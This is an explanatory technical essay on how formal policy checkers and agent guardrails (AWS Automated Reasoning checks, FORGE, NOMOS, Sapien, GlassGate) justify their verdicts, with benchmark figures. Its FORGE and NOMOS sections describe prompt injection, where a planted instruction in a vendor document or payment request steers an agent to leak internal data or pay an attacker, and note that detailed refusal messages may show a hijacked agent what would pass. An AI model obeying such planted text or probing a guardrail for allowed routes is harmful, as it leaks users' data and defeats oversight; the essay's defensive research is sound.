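| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | The rules that support the claim, and one scenario in which it is true |
| Satisfiable | Neither C nor ¬C follows from M ∧ P | One scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false |

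An answer is Valid when the rules and the premise together contradict the denial of the conclusion, and Invalid when they contradict the conclusion itself. Each contradiction has an unsat core, a subset of the statements that is contradictory on its own, and the rules in that core can serve as the explanation. A Satisfiable answer produces neither contradiction, so there is no core to report, and the service returns two example situations instead.

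AWS advises customers to log the supporting rules and the scenario for a Valid answer as proof that the answer was correct. Only the rules can prove this, because the scenario shows that the claim holds in one situation, and a proof has to cover every situation.

A message with several claims gets several findings, and the overall result is the worst of them. AWS ranks Translation Ambiguous as worse than Invalid, so if one sentence provably breaks a rule and another is unclear, the overall result is Translation Ambiguous. A developer then has to open the individual findings to learn which rule the first sentence broke.

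### A park fee with two scenarios

An and colleagues illustrate the Satisfiable finding with a park's admission policy. Regular admission costs $50, and the low-season fee is 75% of that. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount brings a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the fee with credits, which are worth $1 each and cost $0.60, in batches of five. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to the visitor's final spending.

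A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that $35.40 is not enough. The result depends on whether she buys credits:

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Spending before tax | $32.50 | $9 for credits + $23.125 in cash = $32.125 |
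| Spending with tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

She is 35 cents short without credits, but if she uses 15, the most the policy allows, she can afford the visit with 6 cents left over. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, both accepted the chatbot's answer. Both noticed that using credits reduces the discount, and concluded that credits could only make the visit more expensive.

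The checker returned Satisfiable with two scenarios, one with no credits and one with three batches (15 credits). A person would probably call the chatbot's answer wrong, because the visitor asked whether she could get in and there is a way. The solver treats the number of credits as a missing fact, although the visitor can choose it. The service's logic has no quantifiers, so it cannot express "there is some number of credits for which she gets in". Still, the second scenario gives her recourse by showing that buying 15 credits would reverse the outcome.

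Someone has to find that advice among the other values, because a scenario assigns values to the policy's variables whether or not they affect the result. A contrastive reason would have named only the credits. In the published example, the final fee is 38.125 in the scenario where she gets in and 35.75 in the one where she doesn't. The first figure is before tax and the second includes it, so the visit looks more expensive in the case she can afford. An and colleagues describe no step that makes the two scenarios as similar as possible.

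### A refund for denied boarding

The second example comes from Ryanair's refund policy. A passenger writes that her flight operated but she did not travel because the airline denied her boarding, and asks whether she can have a refund. The chatbot says yes. The checker returns Impossible, with two rules:

1. If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, she is not eligible for a refund.
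2. If the airline denied her boarding, she is eligible for a refund.

The three facts about the passenger trigger both rules, making her eligible and ineligible. The two rules form a minimal core, because removing either one resolves the contradiction. All three facts are also necessary, because the first rule applies only if the flight operated and she did not travel, and the second applies only if she was denied boarding.

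The chatbot's answer does not appear in this core. The solver finds the contradiction between the rules and the premise before it checks the conclusion, so it would have returned the same finding if the chatbot had said no. The policy begins with a broad statement that passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund, and lists the exceptions in a later section. The rules are faulty because the language model translated the two passages separately and did not add the exceptions to the first rule.

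Here a short reason helped a person find a fault in the policy that might otherwise have gone unnoticed among dozens of rules. The reason could not show which rule to change. Deleting the second rule would also end the contradiction, but the chatbot would then have to refuse refunds that the airline owes. Only someone who has read the policy can see that the first rule needs an exception.

A customer's message can also cause an Impossible finding if it contradicts itself, for example by saying that she works both full-time and part-time. AWS recommends checking the input first, then the policy. It also warns against rules with no "if" part, such as one that asserts that the user is eligible for leave. With that rule in the policy, any message that mentions not being eligible produces an Impossible finding.

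### Whether the returned rules are minimal

The denied-boarding rules are minimal, but neither the paper nor the technical documentation guarantees that the cited rules will always be. An and colleagues write that the service returns "relevant rules" taken from the solver, with enough information for someone else to verify the result with a theorem prover. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckInvalidFinding* defines the list for an Invalid finding as the policy rules that contradict the claims, and *AutomatedReasoningCheckValidFinding* defines the list for a Valid finding as the rules that support the result.

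The list may therefore include rules that weren't needed to reach the verdict, as unsat cores often do. AWS also doesn't promise to report every independent reason. If a message breaks two separate rules, like the shop's late refund on an opened download, the service may cite only one.

The service does not minimise the facts, so a finding lists every premise that the models translated, including those with no effect on the result. A developer who wants a minimal reason can use a separate solver to run the deletion procedure on the cited rules and premises, which should be quick if the lists are short.

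### 99.4% soundness and 14.9% recall

An and colleagues measured how often the verdicts are right by testing the service on 563 question-answer pairs about written policies. The answers in 377 pairs were correct. The researchers made most of the other 186 by altering correct answers, for instance by removing a necessary condition or changing a yes to a no. The service generated the rules automatically, and nobody vetted them. Because language models can translate the same text differently on different runs, the researchers tested every pair three times, for 1,689 decisions.

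The service approved 179 answers, 169 of them correctly. The headline result is 99.4% "soundness", which An and colleagues define as one minus the share of wrong approvals among *all* decisions:

1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%.

Every answer the service declines to approve counts as a success under this measure. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved everything would still score 67%, because only a third of the pairs were wrong. Of the 179 approvals, 10 were wrong, or 5.6%.

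An and colleagues defend their choice by pointing to the companies that run the chatbots, which handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to end in a wrong approval. A customer reading an approved answer is instead concerned with how likely that answer is to be wrong, which is 5.6%.

The service's caution lowers its recall, the share of correct answers that it approves. It approved 169 of 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%. The table compares it with some of the other methods in the test.

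| Method | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Recall | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| The same, two of three translations enough | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| The same, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 6.6% | 1.3% |
| Three language-model judges, all agreeing | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
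| One judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% | 7.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 86.3% | 10.8% |
| FACTS Grounding, whole response | 991 | 274 | 83.8% | 87.6% | 21.7% |

LINC also translates text into logic and gives it to a theorem prover. It made only one wrong approval, but it failed to translate the text in 696 of the 1,689 cases. The judges are language models that read the policy and the answer and give a verdict without translating either into logic. SelfCheckGPT looks for inconsistencies among several sampled answers, and FACTS Grounding prompts a model to check an answer against its source.

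Translating three times instead of once cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct ones from 317 to 169. Most of the gain in soundness came from approving less, as the share of approvals that were wrong fell only from 7.8% to 5.6%.

The single judge with extended thinking, a Claude Sonnet 4.5, approved nearly four times as many correct answers as the service, and 7.3% of its approvals were wrong. On these figures, a company that only wants verdicts could reasonably use the judge. The service's clearer advantage is that it returns its rules and its translation, which a person can check, while the judge gives only its own account of its reasoning.

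These results make AWS's advertised accuracy look overstated. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" without explaining how AWS measured it. In the later test, the service recognised about 15 of every 100 correct answers, where most readers would expect 99 from that claim. Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 42.4%, and only soundness reached 99%.

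### What human vetting changed

All ten wrong approvals had the support of three translations. The models may have made the same translation error, or the unvetted rules may have been wrong. A smaller test on the Ryanair policy suggests that the rules were part of the problem. An and colleagues compared the service's original rules with a human-corrected version on 62 test items.

With the original rules, the service approved 11 of the 44 correct answers and two wrong ones. After vetting, it approved 20 correct answers and no wrong ones, so recall rose from 25% to 45.5%, though 24 correct answers still weren't approved. The vetting took several hours of work, and only about a third of the test items were kept out of it, so the corrected rules had an advantage on the rest.

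Some of the corrections required a decision about what the airline meant. Under its policy, a passenger may get a refund if her flight is delayed by at least five hours, but it is unclear whether she can still claim one after taking the flight. The policy also covers a death before the day of travel, but it doesn't specify what happens if the death occurs on that day. The airline has to decide which reading is right in such cases, even if a language model can suggest one.

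### Rewriting answers with the findings

Low recall matters less if the chatbot can use the explanation to fix its answer. An and colleagues tested this on customer policies from six businesses, using rules that people had vetted. A language model answered questions about the policies and, whenever the checker returned anything other than Valid, received the finding and rewrote its answer. The share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds.

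The success rate over five rounds depended heavily on the first finding:

| First finding | Became Valid | Average rounds when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% | 2.40 |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% | 1.45 |
| No Translations | 40.0% | 2.33 |
| Translation Ambiguous | 24.6% | 1.71 |
| Impossible | 0% | None succeeded |

Most of the overall gain came from Satisfiable answers. From the two scenarios, the model can identify a condition its answer left out and add it. Ambiguous answers are harder to fix because the problem is often in the policy, where two variables may overlap in meaning. The zero for Impossible is consistent with the denied-boarding case, where the rules conflict with the passenger's own facts and rewording the answer can't change either.

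The same checker supplied the feedback and counted the Valid answers, so the rise to 46% partly measures how well a model can satisfy the checker. The first experiment also didn't include a comparison with a model that tried again without feedback. A second experiment, on the 563 pairs, provides better evidence. The pairs included 14 questions that human annotators marked as unanswerable from the policy. After up to ten rewrites, Automated Reasoning checks approved an answer to one of these questions. The three language-model judges approved answers to nine when they gave the feedback, and three other methods approved answers to all 14.

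The second experiment used unvetted rules, and the share of Valid answers rose only from 10.5% to 23.6% over ten rounds. A single language-model judge accepted 94.6% of the answers after one round.

A rewritten answer can become Valid without becoming useful. The park's chatbot could say, "If you buy no credits, $35.40 is not enough." That follows from the policy, so the checker should approve it, but the visitor still wouldn't learn that buying credits would get her in.

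### What a Valid finding leaves unchecked

The service only reports its findings, so a message it has proved wrong still reaches the customer unless the company's own software stops it. AWS has since built a separate product, Greenlight, which is in preview. It checks each tool call an agent makes and blocks those that violate approved policies, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026).

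A detail that the policy's variables cannot express, like the airline's free upgrade, goes unchecked even when the finding is Valid. AWS gives the example of a student who claims she can hand in homework late because she has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether it is genuine, the checker may find the claim Valid. The finding would probably list the word "fake" as untranslated text, so a developer who shows every Valid answer without reading the untranslated text would miss it.

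The checker also assumes that statements in the conversation are true. AWS states that the checker validates exactly the content it receives and offers no protection against prompt injection, in which someone plants manipulative instructions in the text. If a passenger falsely writes that the airline denied her boarding, the checker can only establish that a refund would follow if this were true. A company would have to compare her statement with its own records.

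The service supports only US English and can check an answer only after it is complete. An and colleagues report an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds per check, which a customer would notice in a live chat.

### A guarantee in one direction

More translations cannot prove that a formula means the same thing as the sentence, because all the models may make the same mistake. In *Safe Autoformalization* (November 2026), Acar and Goldweber proposed a more modest goal for translating rules. The formula may differ from the sentence, as long as it errs in a known direction.

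A formula is *sufficient* if the sentence, as intended, allows every situation the formula allows. Such a formula is safe to enforce because it never lets a violation through, though it may be too strict. A formula is *necessary* if it follows from the sentence, which makes it safe to use as an assumption.

One of their examples is a cloud-security rule that all methods in a "stage" must have logging enabled. A stage is a deployed version of a web service, and its methods are the kinds of request it accepts. A language model wrote ten translations, and the solver sorted them into four groups of equivalent formulas. The two largest groups read:

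- **Strict**, with three translations: the stage has at least one method, and every method has logging.
- **Lenient**, with four translations: if the stage has any methods, they all have logging.

The strict formula entails the lenient one, and they differ only for a stage with no methods. To find a sufficient formula, the system starts from the strictest candidates and moves to a weaker one only if a language model judges that the extra cases it allows still comply with the sentence. Here the extra case is a stage with no methods. Nothing in the sentence supports counting such a stage as compliant, so the system keeps the strict formula.

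A second search starts from the weakest candidates and moves to a stronger one only if the sentence implies the added content. It stops at the lenient formula because the sentence does not imply that any methods exist. The two results differ only when there are no methods, so a developer knows to ask the rule's author about that case. On AWS, a stage with no logging configured is a violation, so the strict reading is correct, but a majority vote would have picked the lenient one.

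Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 such rules. For 44 of them, all the candidate translations were equivalent. On the other 20, their method always chose a safe formula, and 18 of its choices matched an expert's. Majority vote chose an unsafe formula in five cases. The ordering of the formulas seems to matter. When the same language model judged each whole formula separately, it led to an unsafe choice in five cases and rejected every candidate in six.

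A larger test on 152 statements went less well. A language model flagged 13 of the choices as suspect, and a manual review showed that three were unsafe because the model had wrongly accepted a weaker formula. In the other ten, none of the candidates was sufficient. Acar and Goldweber count those ten as abstentions, but their software assumes without checking that the strictest candidates are sufficient, and only the manual review found the cases where they weren't. Nobody reviewed the choices that the model had not flagged, so there may be more than three errors.

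The guarantee also rests on two assumptions. The first is that the language model never accepts a false step. It may reject true ones, which only makes the result stricter or less informative than necessary. In the 20-case test, the model accepted 30 steps, and of the 23 that a solver could decide, one was wrong. The second assumption is that the English sentence has a faithful formal reading against which the steps can be judged true or false. Acar and Goldweber acknowledge that no proof can establish this. They checked their theorems in Lean, a proof-checking language, but the theorems show only what follows if the assumptions hold. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the candidates, judged the steps and flagged the suspect results, so a single misreading could go uncaught through all three stages.

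Acar and Goldweber worked on cloud configurations, and applying the idea to chatbot answers would raise another difficulty. To approve an answer, the solver relies on the rules and the premise, so their translations should be necessary conditions for the originals, while the claim's translation should be a sufficient condition for the claim. To reject an answer, the claim's translation should be a necessary condition instead. Suppose the chatbot promises a *full* refund and the service translates this as "the customer gets a refund". The service could reject the promise if the solver proved that she gets no refund, but it couldn't approve the promise on a proof that she gets one, because the refund might be partial. A checker that both approves and rejects answers would therefore need two translations of each claim, unless one translation matches the claim exactly.

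## FORGE: tracing why an agent's email was blocked

Emailing a summary to a supplier is routine if an agent has read only public documents, but risky if it has also opened the company's merger plans. A rule-based guardrail for agents therefore needs a record of what happened earlier in the session. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a guardrail that records every message, tool call and tool result, along with the earlier events that may have influenced each one. Before the agent acts, FORGE checks the action against rules written in the language Datalog.

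### From the event record to the denial

Datalog is a language of if-then rules. Its engine applies the rules to the known facts, adds the conclusions to those facts, and repeats until it finds nothing new. Rules like the ones below always reach that point, because they can only attach a few labels to events already on the record.

In Palumbo and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor. Someone has planted an instruction in the document to send internal data to an outside address. FORGE numbers the events, and four of them matter here:

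- **v3**: the file system returns the vendor's document.
- **v4**: the agent asks for a sensitive internal file.
- **v5**: the file system returns that file.
- **v6**: the agent tries to send an email to an outside address.

The policy has five rules. The sign ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and".

| | Rule | In words |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | `Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e)` | Untrusted input is tainted |
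| T2 | `Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f)` | So is anything that depends on a tainted event |
| S1 | `HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e)` | Sensitive input carries a secret |
| S2 | `HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasSecret(f)` | So does anything that depends on an event carrying one |
| D1 | `Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)` | Block a message to an outsider if it is tainted and carries a secret |

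FORGE supplies five facts: v3 is untrusted, v5 is sensitive, v6 goes to an outsider, v6 depends on v3, and v6 depends on v5. The engine then derives the denial in five steps.

| Step | Rule | From | New fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1 | v3 is untrusted | v3 is tainted |
| 2 | T2 | v6 depends on v3; step 1 | v6 is tainted |
| 3 | S1 | v5 is sensitive | v5 carries a secret |
| 4 | S2 | v6 depends on v5; step 3 | v6 carries a secret |
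| 5 | D1 | v6 goes to an outsider; steps 2 and 4 | Deny v6 |

The reason for the denial consists of the five recorded facts and five rules in this derivation, without the intermediate conclusions. This set is minimal because the engine could not derive the denial if any one of the ten were missing. The user's original request is also on the record, but the derivation does not use it.

The full record also contains longer routes. The agent asked for the sensitive file after seeing the vendor's document, so v4 depends on v3, v5 depends on v4, and the taint also reaches the email through the sensitive file. A deletion search could discard the direct link between v3 and v6 and return this detour, which is also minimal but has six facts. Most readers wouldn't want the extra detail, and a designer can avoid it by moving the rules and the dependency links into the background. Every route then gives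 the same three facts: the vendor's document is untrusted, the internal file is sensitive, and the email goes to an outsider.

### Derivations and minimal reasons

Unlike a MUS, which is only a set, a derivation has an order. The table above shows that the email picked up the taint and the secret separately before the last rule combined them. A reader given only the ten statements would have to work that out.

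A conclusion can also have several derivations from the same facts. Charoensit, Carral and colleagues, in *Rule-aware Datalog Fact Explanation Using Group-SAT Solver*, give an example in which the only recorded fact is that Alice is her own boss. One rule makes every boss a manager, so Alice is a manager. The same conclusion follows from two other rules, that anyone who is their own boss is a CEO and that every CEO is a manager. There are two reasons for calling Alice a manager if reasons include rules as well as facts, but only one if they include facts alone.

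Like a solver's proof, a derivation can contain statements that the conclusion doesn't need. In another of the paper's examples, one derivation uses one fact and two rules, while a second derivation of the same conclusion uses all of these plus two more facts and another rule. A log of the engine's steps therefore can't be relied on to give a minimal reason.

Charoensit and colleagues turn the search for such reasons into a MUS problem. They give each fact, recorded or derived, a letter that can be true or false, and write each application of a rule as an if-then statement between letters. For the email, let u, s and x stand for the untrusted document, the sensitive file and the outside address, and p and q for the email's dependence on v3 and v5. The derived facts are t₃ and t₆ (v3 and v6 are tainted), h₅ and h₆ (v5 and v6 carry a secret), and n (FORGE denies the email). The encoding is:

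- the recorded facts: u, s, x, p, q
- the rule applications: u → t₃; p ∧ t₃ → t₆; s → h₅; q ∧ h₅ → h₆; x ∧ t₆ ∧ h₆ → n
- the opposite of the conclusion: ¬n

These statements contradict one another because the facts and rule applications imply n. With ¬n in the background, the only MUS contains the other ten statements, the same ten as before. An ordinary MUS program such as MARCO can now find it.

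A single rule may apply several times. The detour through the sensitive file uses T2 three times, which produces three if-then statements, though a reader would count one rule. Two different rules can also produce identical statements, and the program would report both rules even if either was enough. Charoensit and colleagues solve both problems by putting all the statements from one rule into a labelled group, which the program must keep or remove as a whole. In their tests on 24 rule collections, listing all the minimal reasons took milliseconds once a filter had removed facts with no connection to the conclusion.

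### Why the agent tried to send it

The reason for the block uses "depends" in a broad sense. FORGE links each message the language model produces to everything in the conversation history that the model received. This is cautious because a missing link could let a leak through, while extra links can only make this policy stricter. "v6 depends on v3" therefore means that the agent had the vendor's document in its conversation history when it wrote the email, though the document may not have affected what it wrote.

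The guardrail would deny the email for the same reason whether the agent fell for the planted instruction, misunderstood its task, or ignored the instruction and wrote the vendor a harmless reply after reading both files. Palumbo and colleagues deliberately don't distinguish these cases. They treat the agent as a black box that may attempt anything, and write of the attempted email that "we need not model why it made that choice". This makes the guardrail independent of the model's reasoning, but the stated reason explains only why the email was blocked, not why the agent tried to send it.

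### When the reason is something missing

FORGE can also block an action because the record lacks something. One example rule denies a protected call that has no approval:

`Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a)`

The record does not list missing approvals. Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, a convention called the closed-world assumption. The engine derives all the approvals the record supports before it applies the rule containing "not".

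A search for a minimal set of recorded facts would return "this is a protected call", which is equally true of calls that FORGE allows, so it would not explain the block. The reason must include the missing approval as a separate item. The definition of a sufficient reason permits this because it starts from a complete list that gives every fact a value, including "approval: no". Charoensit and colleagues leave negation to future work, so their encoding would have to be extended to cover such denials.

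Absences are also harder to verify. An auditor can confirm that v5 was sensitive by looking at one file, but to confirm that nobody approved a call, they have to know that the record contains every approval. It might be missing one that a manager gave by phone.

The check for the missing item can also fail. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate an airline's policy into Datalog five times, and tested each version in 15 simulated conversations. Eight of the 75 conversations failed, seven of them on a single task in which FORGE wrongly blocked a cancellation. The main fault was a rule that required a covered reason for every cancellation, although the airline's policy requires one only when the customer relies on travel insurance. The check for reasons also failed to recognise the customer's phrasing. An explanation that the customer had given no valid reason would have matched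 FORGE's facts but not the airline's policy.

When a guardrail blocks an action because something is missing, the reason can puzzle the person concerned, as a case in *NOMOS* shows. A customer confirmed a flight booking, but the agent's first attempt failed because of a data-format error. The guardrail blocked the second attempt for lack of confirmation, because each confirmation covers only one attempt. The customer had said yes and would probably call that reason wrong. Asking again would have solved the problem, but the agent apologised for a "system restriction" and handed the customer to a human colleague, naming the rule in its summary.

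Still, knowing what is missing often helps the agent find a remedy. It can't undo having read the vendor's document, but it can obtain a missing approval. In one demonstration, a coding agent tried to publish its changes to a web application, and FORGE blocked it because the changes had not passed a security scan. The block message included an instruction to run the scanner. The scanner found a flaw that would have let outsiders tamper with database queries, and the agent fixed it, scanned again and published the code.

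### What the agent hears after a block

Guardrails for agents differ in how much of the reason for a decision they return. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that uses a language model to write a new policy for each task, based only on the user's request and the tools' documentation. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the invoices and then pay Acme the amount shown.

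| Guardrail | What the agent receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE | A message and a suggestion | The email would leak sensitive data under the influence of untrusted input; do not email external addresses |
| *NOMOS* | The rule's identifier and its policy clause | BAN-AUTO-FBD-02: the user must have named the recipient, or the recipient must be in the transaction history |
| Sapien | The argument that failed, the test it failed, and the code of that test | The amount of the payment does not match the invoice |

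None of these is a minimal reason in the sense defined above. FORGE's message about the email gives the general pattern of the violation but mentions neither the vendor's document nor the internal file. If one of the two were mislabeled, an engineer who saw only that message would not know which to check. The suggestion also goes further than the rule, which blocks external emails only if they are both tainted and secret.

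The rules in *NOMOS* store the exact sentence of the written policy, but the block message shown in the paper paraphrases it. The paraphrase is close enough to act on, though an auditor would want the original wording.

Sapien's feedback is the most precise of the three, because the agent can read the test that its call failed. This can help when the generated policy is wrong. For example, a policy might look for "London Luxury Hotel" when the database lists the hotel as "London Luxury". The agent can see the mismatch in the code but can't change the policy, so if the task requires that hotel, the agent may have no permitted way to continue.

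### How often agents recovered

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks in simulated customer service. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview served as agents, and Claude Opus 4.5 also played the customer. Each model attempted each task four times with FORGE and four times without it, for a total of 1,968 trials in each condition. The agents' instructions included the written policy in both conditions.

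With FORGE, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, while Gemini's fell by 1.5.

FORGE blocked 246 calls in 199 trials, and the agents still completed the task in 160 of those trials. On airline tasks, they succeeded in 76% of trials with a block and 82% of trials without one. On retail tasks, the rates were 82% and 88%. The largest category of blocked calls, with 85, involved missing checks or consent, such as changing an order before the customer had agreed. An agent can usually fix this with one lookup or one question.

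The improvement was concentrated where FORGE intervened. In 33 combinations of airline task and model, FORGE blocked at least one call in the four trials, and the success rate was 38.6% without FORGE and 69.7% with it. In the other 117 combinations, the success rate was 84.8% with or without FORGE.

Agents recovered far less often in some other settings:

| Setting | Measure of recovery | Result |
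|---|---|---|
| FORGE, airline service | Trials with a block that succeeded | 52 of 68 (76%) |
| FORGE, retail service | Trials with a block that succeeded | 108 of 131 (82%) |
| FORGE, drug-safety research | Trials that obtained the missing approval and finished correctly | 15 of 15 |
| FORGE, AgentDojo, rules about each action's target | Attack-free runs with a block that succeeded | 36 of 151 (24%) |
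| FORGE, AgentDojo, stricter rules | Attack-free runs with a block that succeeded | 10 of 287 (3%) |
| Sapien, Toolathlon | Blocked actions resolved within one retry | 84% of 233 |
| Sapien, AgentDojo | Blocked calls followed by a permitted call | 17 of 54 (31%) |

AgentDojo is a set of short office, travel and banking tasks for testing agents against planted instructions. Toolathlon's tasks are longer and give the agent hundreds of tools. The measures differ too much for a ranking, but the results suggest that recovery depends heavily on whether a permitted route exists. In the drug-safety trials, FORGE's message named the tool that grants approval and included an instruction to keep calling it until it succeeded. The stricter AgentDojo policy blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text, however the message is worded. Tiffany and colleagues explain Sapien's low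 figure on AgentDojo in a similar way. Most blocks there stopped the action that the task required, so the agent repeated the call or gave up.

### Whether the explanation made the difference

The customer-service trials can't separate the message's effect on the success rate from the block's, because FORGE introduced both together. The benchmark mainly compares the final state of the database with the correct one, so blocking a wrong cancellation can turn a failure into a success even if the agent learns nothing from the message. A refusal without the message might also have been enough to make the agents reread the policy in their instructions.

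A third condition, in which the guardrail blocks the same calls but returns only "denied", would isolate the effect of the explanation. None of the three papers includes this condition. *NOMOS* reports higher success on airline tasks with its guardrail than without it, but does not vary the message the guardrail returns, and Tiffany and colleagues always return the failed test.

Such an experiment would also need to look for harm, since a hijacked agent can learn from a precise reason what would pass. In the banking tests in *NOMOS*, the guardrail stopped every payment to the attacker's account. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, however, the planted instruction prompted the agent to pay someone already in the user's transaction history, which the policy allows. The refusal message describes that exception. It may have led the agent to make these payments, or the agent may have misread the planted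 instruction, which in most of these cases mentioned a friend's account number.

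## An agent gateway: why a permission is harder to explain than a block

FORGE's messages explain only the calls it blocks, but an auditor investigating a data leak needs to know why the guardrail permitted the harmful call. GlassGate, a policy that Arunkumar and colleagues wrote to test explanations, shows why permissions are harder to explain than blocks.

GlassGate allows or blocks an agent's tool call using ten features: the tool, the scope of access (such as read, write or admin), the target domain, three flags for personal data, credentials and financial data, the caller's authorization level and role, the declared intent, and the number of earlier violations. Each feature has a short list of possible values, so there are 124,416 possible requests. A program can run the policy on all of them to check exactly whether a set of facts forces a decision.

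This test policy, mentioned earlier, has eight blocking rules and a default of "allow". The first matching rule blocks the call, but because all eight have the same effect, their order determines only which rule appears in the log.

### One email, blocked and then permitted

In one test case, an agent tries to email someone on the public web. The message contains credentials and personal data. The caller is an analyst with no authorization, the scope is "read", the declared intent is "destructive", and the session already has two violations. GlassGate blocks the email, and the only minimal reason is that the tool sends email, the domain is public, and the message contains credentials.

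Most of the other facts look at least as alarming. The personal data, the missing authorization, the analyst's role, the destructive intent and the two violations each match part of some blocking rule, but none contributes to this block. Arunkumar and colleagues made the rules overlap so that such distractors would be common. Blocked requests have 3.55 of them on average, and 91% have at least two.

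If we take out the credentials and change nothing else, GlassGate permits the email. Explaining that decision means showing that at least one condition fails in each of the eight rules.

| Rule | Blocks a call if | What rules it out here |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Credentials go to the public web or an unknown domain by email, web post or file write | No credentials |
| R2 | The tool transfers a payment without elevated authorization | The tool |
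| R3 | The intent is destructive, the caller is not an admin, and the tool can change or delete data | The tool |
| R4 | A caller with no authorization asks for write or admin scope | The scope |
| R5 | Personal data leaves the company and the intent is external sharing | The intent |
| R6 | The session has two violations and the scope is admin | The scope |
| R7 | An intern exports financial data in bulk | The role, the intent or the lack of financial data |
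| R8 | The domain is unknown and the scope is write or admin | The domain or the scope |

For each of R1 to R6, only one fact rules it out, so the reason for the permission must include the tool, the scope, the intent and the lack of credentials. Those four facts also rule out R7 and R8. The permission therefore has only one minimal reason, which contains one more fact than the reason for the block.

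One of the four, the email's *destructive* intent, looks strange as a reason to permit it. It matters only because an intent of external sharing would have triggered R5. A log that printed the raw values would make the destructive intent appear to count in the email's favour. To make sense to a reader, the log would have to show which condition failed, by printing "the declared intent is not external sharing".

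### Why adding rules lengthens only the permissions

The shop's two refund rules have the same asymmetry. One refuses late requests and the other refuses opened downloads, so {late} alone is enough for a refusal. If a customer returns an unopened book on time, permitting the refund requires showing that neither rule applies. There are two minimal reasons that show this, "not late and not digital" and "not late and not opened". They mirror the corrections {late, digital} and {late, opened} found earlier, because correcting a refusal by both rules also means making sure that neither applies.

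In general, showing that all the conditions of one rule were met is enough to explain a block, while explaining a permission requires a failed condition from every rule. If the shop had ten unrelated rules with two conditions each, a block could be explained with two facts, but a permission would need ten.

GlassGate's reasons are shorter than that because its rules share features. A read-only scope, for instance, rules out R4, R6 and R8. A minimal reason for a permission has three to six facts, compared with two or three for a block. No pair of features can rule out all eight rules, so a permission needs at least three.

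Permissions are also more likely than blocks to have several reasons. Arunkumar and colleagues found more than one minimal reason for 52% of all requests. Of the 67,876 blocked requests Arunkumar counts, 24,308 (36%) have more than one, which implies that about 71% of permitted requests do. A log that gives one reason for a permission therefore usually leaves out others.

The longer reasons are still easier to verify. A program can confirm that a set of facts guarantees a permission by checking that every rule has a condition that contradicts one of the facts. Blocks can't always be checked one rule at a time. If a shop had one rule against refunds on opened downloads and another against refunds on opened physical goods, "opened" alone would force a refusal, even though it doesn't fully satisfy either rule. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision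 Lists*, proved that finding a minimal reason is NP-hard for ordered rule lists in general. In their experiments, though, a solver handled practical lists efficiently and could usually find every reason.

### Teaching a small model to find the reason

The owner of GlassGate can use the deletion procedure to find a minimal reason in ten checks, one for each feature. Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether a language model could learn to find one without access to the policy. The model gets one request and the decision, then has 30 turns. In each turn, it can either run GlassGate on an altered request or check whether a particular set of facts is sufficient. An answer counts as exact only if it is a minimal reason.

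With no training on the task and extended thinking off, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an exact answer in 58% of 120 cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 16%. Both tended to include one fact too many. Adding a one-sentence instruction to remove any fact the decision didn't need raised the rates to 75% and 43%.

Claude Sonnet 5 scored 50%, mainly because in 55 cases it wrote prose instead of the structured reply the test required, and so received no credit. These failures were concentrated in cases with long reasons. In 18 cases, all of them permissions, the smallest reason had four facts, and Sonnet failed this way on 17 of them.

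Arunkumar and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on worked examples. Some examples came from the deletion procedure. Others came from Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and the researchers kept these only if the answer was exact. They tested the trained models on 64 GlassGate cases and on 48 cases from three public policies that the models had never seen. Haiku, with the extra sentence, is included for comparison, though it ran on only 47 of the 48 public-policy cases.

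| Model | Exact on GlassGate | Exact on new policies | Sufficient on new policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no training | 0% | 8% | 85% |
| Trained on 148 examples from the Claude models | 53% | 50% | 77% |
| Trained on 148 examples from the deletion procedure | 69% | 40% | 98% |
| Trained on 2,000 examples from the deletion procedure | 92% | 48% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no training on the task | 81% | 100% | 100% |

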